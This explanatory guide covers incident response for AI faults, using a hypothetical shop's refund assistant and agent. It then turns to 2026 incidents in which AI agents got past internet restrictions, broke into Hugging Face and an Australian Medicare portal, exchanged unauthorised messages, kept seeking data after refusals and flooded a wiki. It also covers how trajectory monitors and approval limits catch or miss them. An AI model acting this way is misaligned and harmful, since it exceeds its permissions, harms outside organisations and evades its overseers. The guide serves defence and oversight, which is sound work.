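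Security teams sometimes delay so they can gather evidence about an attacker. Nelson and colleagues describe letting the attacker continue in a controlled environment, but warn that this can be dangerous. This reason for delay doesn't apply to a malfunction, which has no attacker to observe or alert. Engineers may still worry that an intermittent fault will vanish when they change something. They can deal with this by moving customers to the old version and keeping the faulty one running on a server that no customer can reach.

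### When a hasty change adds a second fault

Suppose that in the first hour someone adds "Never tell customers they have 60 days to return an item" to the system prompt. This stops the faulty answers, but it also stops the 200 correct answers a day about the one brand that allows 60 days, which leaves the shop with a smaller fault. The shop's rule only flags deadlines other than 30 days, so it raises no alerts and the dashboard shows the problem as fully fixed.

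Evidence from real systems also suggests caution in changing prompts. The length limit Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt did damage despite weeks of internal testing, and an engineer who changes a prompt during an incident will test the change far less.

A hasty change is most dangerous when it puts the system into a state nobody has tried before. Rolling back or switching to fixed text carries less of this risk because staff know how the old version behaves and can read the text. If a patch is the only option, an engineer can first test it on a copy of the system with stored refund questions, including some about the 60-day brand. She should also make one change at a time, because if two people patch the prompt and the routing at the same time and the flags stop, nobody will know which change worked.

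Temporary fixes need an end date. Nelson and colleagues suggest classifying them by how long they may stay in place, for example a few hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Anthropic's workaround for disappearing words stayed in place for eight months and hid the compiler bug throughout.

### The records needed to reproduce an odd answer

An engineer who has only a screenshot of the chat can't tell whether the model, the search step or a server was at fault. To rebuild the answer, she needs these records:

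| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system prompt and earlier messages | A retired instruction or lost context |
| Raw answer, before any formatting or filtering | Whether the model or later software introduced the error |
| Versions of the model, prompt, search index and serving software | Which change came just before the fault |
| Sampling settings, and the random seed if there is one | Whether randomness alone could explain the answer |
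| Text of the retrieved documents | An outdated policy |
| Route, server and type of chip | A fault on part of the fleet |
| Time and session number | Which other answers to compare |

The Coalition for Secure AI publishes a similar list of fields to log, designed mainly to catch attackers. The list includes retrieved documents and the model version but has no separate entries for sampling settings, servers or chips, though the coalition asks elsewhere for records of configurations and parameters. Without those fields, engineers would have struggled to trace any of Anthropic's three faults of 2025.

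Even with a complete record, the model may give a different answer the second time. The coalition advises firms to keep the raw output because they can't count on generating it again. But the right record can make an intermittent fault far easier to reproduce. For example, to an outside observer, the shop's assistant gets one refund question in five wrong. If the engineer puts the stored holiday policy back into the prompt, the assistant will probably say "60 days" nearly every time.

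The coalition recommends making copies before containment, including one of the database that the search step uses. This can delay stopping the harm. If copying takes two hours, another 133 customers receive wrong deadlines. A firm that saves a snapshot with every release already has the copy.

Short retention causes a worse problem. If the shop deletes conversations after seven days to protect its customers' privacy, the record will be gone when a customer discovers a wrong deadline a month later. One compromise is to delete the text after a week but keep the versions, route, document numbers and stated deadline for 90 days. When the shop declares an incident, it should also suspend deletion for the affected answers, within limits set by legal staff.

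### From cause to repair

If an update contained 16 changes, engineers can find the one that caused the fault by testing a copy with eight of the changes, then four, then two, then one. When one refund answer in five is wrong, a test of 20 refund questions has about a 1% chance of missing the fault. This method relies on there being a single cause. With two overlapping faults, as at Anthropic, both halves can fail, and the engineers have to search each half separately.

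Microsoft advises firms to design a process that can continue even when investigators find no single defect. The shop might never learn why the search step began selecting the holiday policy, but it can remove the old document, give every policy an expiry date and test the changes with 50 refund questions.

One successful test doesn't prove that a repair worked. Microsoft recommends a *watch period* after each stage, with a written condition for ending it. If a reader checks 1% of the shop's traffic, she sees about 80 refund answers a day. If she finds no wrong deadlines in 300 answers, which takes nearly four days, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refund answers give a wrong deadline. Using a rule to check all 8,000 daily refund answers would give her the same confidence in about an hour. The watch period should also include the conditions that triggered the fault, such as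 a session that has been idle for an hour.

During this period, complaints don't reliably show whether the fault is fixed, because customers who heard "60 days" before the repair will keep complaining for another month. Staff should sort complaints by the date of the faulty answer, or they may reopen an incident that is over.

### Correcting the harm and publishing the lessons

At $6 each, honouring the 2,133 wrong deadlines from the exercise costs the shop about $12,800. If the shop writes to these customers before their 30 days run out, some will return their shoes in time, reducing the bill. A firm can therefore reduce the harm after exposure has ended, but only if it kept enough records to know whom to contact. It may also be legally required to pay. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply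 for a bereavement fare after travelling.

The coalition recommends a blameless review within one or two weeks of the resolution, with a timeline "from detection through resolution". For a silent fault, the review should start earlier, from the change that caused the fault. In the shop's exercise, a timeline starting at detection would leave out the first 28 of the 32 hours, so the review would not cover why nobody noticed the fault during that time.

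Nelson and colleagues add that firms should often share lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery can take months. An early warning could also protect the customers of other firms that use the same serving software.

### What the main guidance adds

Most of this sequence comes from cybersecurity, and the published guidance fits malfunctions unevenly.

SP 800-61 Revision 3 covers only adverse cybersecurity events. It defines an incident as a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or security policy. A refund error caused by the shop's own authorised update would usually meet neither condition, but the advice on triage, temporary fixes and contracts still applies.

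The Coalition for Secure AI gives the most specific technical advice, with separate containment measures for each type of system. For one that retrieves documents, it suggests quarantining the data source, which is the right step for the shop. Some of its other measures suit attacks better than bugs. For a basic language model, it suggests lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness. That would not have fixed Anthropic's missing words, which engineers first noticed with the temperature at zero. For an assistant with memory, it suggests purging the conversation history, which would have worsened the forgetfulness that Claude Code's users were already complaining about.

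Microsoft's staged approach fits malfunctions best because it works even when the cause is unknown and there is no opponent. One of its first measures, blocking known bad inputs, is less useful here because the shop's customers asked ordinary questions. The shop would have to block bad answers instead.

NIST has begun to address the gap. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, proposed separating attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction, and gave hallucination and sycophancy as examples of malfunction. In the workshop report it published in November, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The report sets no deadlines. Raunak and Cihon's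 slides also focus the work on harm to national security and public safety, so even a finished Part B may be of little use to a shop with a bad refund policy.

| Guidance | Most useful for a malfunction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Triage, authority, time limits on workarounds | Covers only cybersecurity |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Fields to log, containment by type of system | Mostly assumes an attacker |
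| Microsoft | Containment within an hour, watch periods | Doesn't say how long to watch |
| NIST's workshop report | Recognises malfunction as a separate problem | A plan, with no procedure yet |

### When the firm rents its model

Many firms, probably including a shop like this, rent a model from a supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the supplier responsible for the model's robustness and the servers, and the customer responsible for prompts, filtering and detecting incidents. Under this division, the shop has to notice faults in a system whose inner workings it can't see.

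A supplier may change the model or its servers without notice, as Chauvin and colleagues suspected some commercial services of doing. If such a change breaks the shop's assistant, the shop's engineers can't fix it by rolling back their own software. Only the supplier can restore the old model, and the supplier may have retired it.

The supplier also has much of the evidence. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reports that NIST's workshop discussed how suppliers, resellers and cloud firms may control the technical records and the means of repair. Participants called for contracts with audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. Nelson and colleagues add that the contract should state who may act on whose behalf, for example by deactivating a service. Suppliers can compare reports from many customers, so they may recognise a fault before any single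 customer could.

For the shop, a useful contract would include terms like these:

- A fixed, dated version of the model, with notice before the supplier withdraws it.
- Notice of changes to servers, default settings and serving software as well as the model, since none of Anthropic's 2025 faults came from new weights.
- Access to the previous version for at least 30 days after a change.
- Notice within 24 hours once the supplier confirms a quality fault, with its start time and the affected request numbers.
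- Logs of the route and settings for each request, kept for an agreed period.
- A contact who answers at night.

Early notice from the supplier is valuable. At the shop's fault rate, the five weeks that passed before Anthropic publicly described its 2025 routing bug would mean 56,000 faulty answers. But even the best notice clause can't help until the supplier has recognised the fault.

A small business has little power to negotiate with its AI supplier, but it can keep its own copies of prompts and answers, run probes, and prepare a second supplier as a fallback. The second model needs its own tests, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security firm, similarly recommends that customers using AI agents keep independent logs, because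 the supplier holds the agent's own record.

### Reporting to the authorities

Most anomalous outputs don't have to be reported to a regulator. The main AI laws require reporting only for severe harm or dangerous loss of control, and they apply mostly to developers.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | When the provider becomes aware of the incident |
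| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider learns that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe one happened |

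Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between its system and a serious incident. The deadlines in the table are the latest dates allowed. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms that count as serious incidents: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, but not an ordinary AI shop assistant.

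The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives July 27 as the date the changes came into force and describes fixed delays for the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since August 2, 2026. That duty, set out in Article 73, applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether providers must report incidents before the other high-risk duties start. A provider should get legal advice before assuming that it has nothing to report until 2027. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers under the exclusive supervision of the EU's AI Office must now report directly to it.

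The largest general-purpose models have separate rules. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These deadlines match the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the duty to report comes from the Act.

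California's SB 53 requires developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include death or injury from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception can count even if no one has been hurt. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law but kept the act's shorter reporting deadline.

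The wrong refund deadlines, the goblins, the stray Thai characters and the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code would fall below these thresholds. A repeat of GPT-4o's flattery could trigger the EU's 15-day deadline if a user suffered serious psychological harm and the developer had reason to connect it with the model. Other laws can apply to outputs that the AI laws don't cover. If the shop's assistant showed one customer another's address, that could be a personal data breach, which EU law generally requires the firm to report within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

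All these reporting deadlines run from when a firm learns of a problem, not from when the fault begins, so a developer that takes five weeks to recognise a serious incident can still report it on time. New York's standard of reasonable belief is somewhat stricter, because a developer with strong evidence can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. But the standard doesn't help with a fault that nobody has looked for.

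## What changes when the system acts as well as answers?

So far the shop's assistant has only answered questions. Suppose the shop now lets it issue refunds, change delivery addresses and email customers. That makes it an *agent*, a model that uses tools to take steps on its own. A tool is any software the model can operate. The model writes a request, such as a refund for a particular order. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. A task may take three steps or several thousand.

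A wrong deadline does no harm until a customer relies on it, but a wrong refund costs the shop money as soon as the agent pays it.

### One action can be enough

The shop's judge detects a fault by a change in the rate of flags. If the agent emails a voucher to every customer by mistake, the incident is a single action, so there is no rate to estimate. A monitor that checks a random 1% of actions has a 99% chance of missing it. A monitor that checks every action afterwards will find it, but only after the emails have gone out.

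Exposure, until now a count of faulty answers, therefore has to include what each action does and whether the firm can reverse it:

lasting harm = Σ (wrong actions of one kind × harm of each × share of the harm the firm can't undo)

| Wrong actions | Harm of each | Share the shop can't undo | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 changed addresses | $20 | 5% | $500 |
| 100 refunds | $60 | 30% | $1,800 |
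| 1 email with a $5 voucher to 400,000 customers, a tenth of whom use it | $200,000 | 100% | $200,000 |

When an AI system enters wrong delivery addresses for a shop's orders, the shop can undo fewer of the mistakes as time passes. Staff can correct an address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but after that they have to ask whoever received the shoes to send them back.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a minor leak by a research model. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it got past the restrictions on its internet access and posted them on a public site for a programming contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by a rival's model. The post revealed only a clever training trick, but closing it would have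 been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

### The detection record of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, and some of the agents searched other people's systems for answers.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, its monitoring uses language models to sort security records, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords and digital keys that give access to its systems. It didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the material, so it used a model it could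 run on its own computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection probably took at least two days. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

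OpenAI could have known much earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. The security team opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but its leaders didn't know how significant the messages were. As with GPT-4o's flattery, people inside the firm had noticed something odd, but those who could stop it hadn't understood what it meant.

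The Medicare case took longer. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after that.

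In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and the government believes no personal data was involved. The portal's owner hadn't noticed anything. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the access open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the break-ins.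 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later raised the number of cases to four, all in the same partner's evaluations.

| Case | Start | First to notice | Developer recognised it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in a review | By August 12 | September 10 |
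| Anthropic's three cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in a review | July 24 | July 27, with one organisation still to reach |

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three cases by the next day. Evidence of the earliest case had been in its records for about three months, but Anthropic hadn't looked for it. Sampling wouldn't have helped much, because a random 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six relevant runs.

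Most warnings about faulty answers came from users' complaints, but agents can harm people who have never used the product and don't know whom to blame. For example, agents from OpenAI wrote about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators were already deleting the pages in June, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode only in September, a day after outside researchers published it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

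Actions leave clearer traces than wrong answers, which helps detection. A monitor needs the returns policy to recognise a wrong deadline, but it doesn't have to understand the task to detect that an agent has contacted an unrelated company. Hugging Face's alarm and OpenAI's July 19 alarm both came from this kind of security monitoring.

OpenAI has since told an Australian parliamentary committee that it monitors tests in real time. It says this let it notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). If the 48 hours ran from the access itself, that is much faster than the 83 days in the Medicare case. Australia also plans to make such reports mandatory, though its announcement set no deadlines or penalties.

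### Watching the whole sequence

Suppose a customer complains about a damaged pair of shoes. The agent refunds her, sends a replacement and adds a voucher as an apology. The shop allows each of these steps, but together they give her the shoes, her money back and a bonus. A monitor that checks only whether each action is allowed will approve all three.

A *trajectory monitor* reads the task, each action and result so far, and where possible the model's written reasoning, then judges what the steps are leading to. OpenAI built one after the research model ignored several restrictions during internal use. The company paused access to the model, then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the steps and decides whether to continue.

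To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, so it restored limited access. It doesn't give the catch rate or the number of false alarms, and the replays didn't always reproduce the misbehaviour. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. A firm that grades severity by what an action could have done would have rated that miss as serious.

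The safeguards also help only where they are running. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. Its monitoring of models' reasoning hadn't been running on those evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim comes from a backtest and relies on a good deal of hindsight, since OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

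Reading whole sequences takes a lot of computing. If a monitor rereads everything after each step of a 1,000-step task, it reads about 500,000 steps in total. If it rereads everything after every 20 steps, it reads 25,500, but up to 20 actions can happen before a check. A reasonable compromise is to check at intervals and also just before any action that the firm can't reverse.

The shop would have to change one part of OpenAI's design and send the alert to staff rather than the user. OpenAI's users were its own employees, but the shop's users are customers, and a customer who is about to get free shoes is the wrong person to ask whether the agent should continue.

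### Limits and approval

The shop can decide what the agent may do alone according to how easily staff can undo it:

| Action | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Always | Not needed |
| Change an address | Before the parcel leaves | Afterwards |
| Pay a refund | Up to $100 each and $1,500 an hour in total | Above either limit |
| Send an email | To one customer at a time | To a group |
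| Delete an account | Never | Always, with a copy kept for 30 days |

The limit on the hourly total matters because a fault can produce many small refunds, each within the $100 limit. The hourly limit also caps losses before anyone detects the fault. If a fault went unnoticed for 28 hours, as in the shop's exercise, the agent could pay out at most $42,000, whatever the cause.

The shop can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If group emails wait an hour before they go out, the monitor has an hour to detect a problem, where previously it had no time. The voucher email costs the shop nothing if somebody cancels it within that hour.

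Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt, as happened when OpenAI told its research model to post only on Slack. A firm also can't count on the agent to stop itself. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents.

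Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. The shop could similarly count "I couldn't do this, so I've passed it to a colleague" as a success when it scores the agent's work.

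### Pausing and revoking credentials

Since the incident, OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In the earlier cases of faulty answers, by contrast, the system kept running while engineers looked for evidence that something was wrong.

Even in the 30 minutes allowed for checking one alert, an agent can take many actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which averages about 160 an hour, or 80 in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to eventually have software shut down severe cases by itself.

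A pause can leave work half finished. If the pause comes after the agent cancels an order but before it refunds the customer, she has neither the shoes nor the money. The shop therefore needs a record of incomplete tasks so that staff can finish or reverse each one.

Pausing an agent doesn't invalidate credentials it has copied or passed to other agents, so the firm has to revoke them separately. This is quick if each agent has its own credentials that expire after the task. If the agent shares a password with the warehouse software, revoking it also locks out that software and stops deliveries.

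Revoking credentials only closes the routes that staff know about. By July 8, OpenAI had revoked the credentials its agents had obtained and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents regained internet access that day by another route. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing the others takes more work, but it doesn't require staff to have found everything the intruder took.

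### The price of blocking in advance

Blocking an irreversible action is better than detecting it afterwards, but a firm that does so also pays for many needless stops. Suppose the shop's agent takes 20,000 actions a day and the software holds 0.5% of them, or 100, for approval. If each approval takes five minutes of a staff member's time and costs $3, the shop spends $300 a day. If one held action in 1,000 is harmful, the shop spends $3,000 for each harmful action it stops. That is worth paying to stop the $200,000 voucher email, but not to stop a $60 refund.

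Needless stops also add up over long tasks. If the monitor wrongly pauses one step in 1,000, it will interrupt about 2% of 20-step tasks at least once, but 63% of 1,000-step tasks. At night, each interruption may last until somebody comes to work. Staff who have approved a long run of harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less.

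A more basic objection is that the agents in several of these incidents had already got past blocks. Albanese said that the agent in the Medicare case "didn't accept no for an answer". Blocks therefore need to be backed by detection, and refused requests are useful evidence for detecting a problem. The Medicare agent had failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. An ordinary program might make one such request by mistake, but an agent that keeps looking for the same data elsewhere after a refusal should be paused immediately.

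### Harm before release

All these incidents arose in testing, training or internal use. A canary release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible for the intrusion there had no customers and was never meant for the public.

Developers often test dangerous abilities with fewer safeguards than customers get, to measure what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had also found model activity beyond the intended limits of their tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is somewhat reassuring about the released product, but it also means that safeguards were weakest when the models were attempting the most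 dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools. Anthropic argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

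The shop has a smaller version of this problem, because the refund agent could pay out real money during a test. The test copy therefore needs a dummy payment system, invented customers, and credentials that give access to nothing else.
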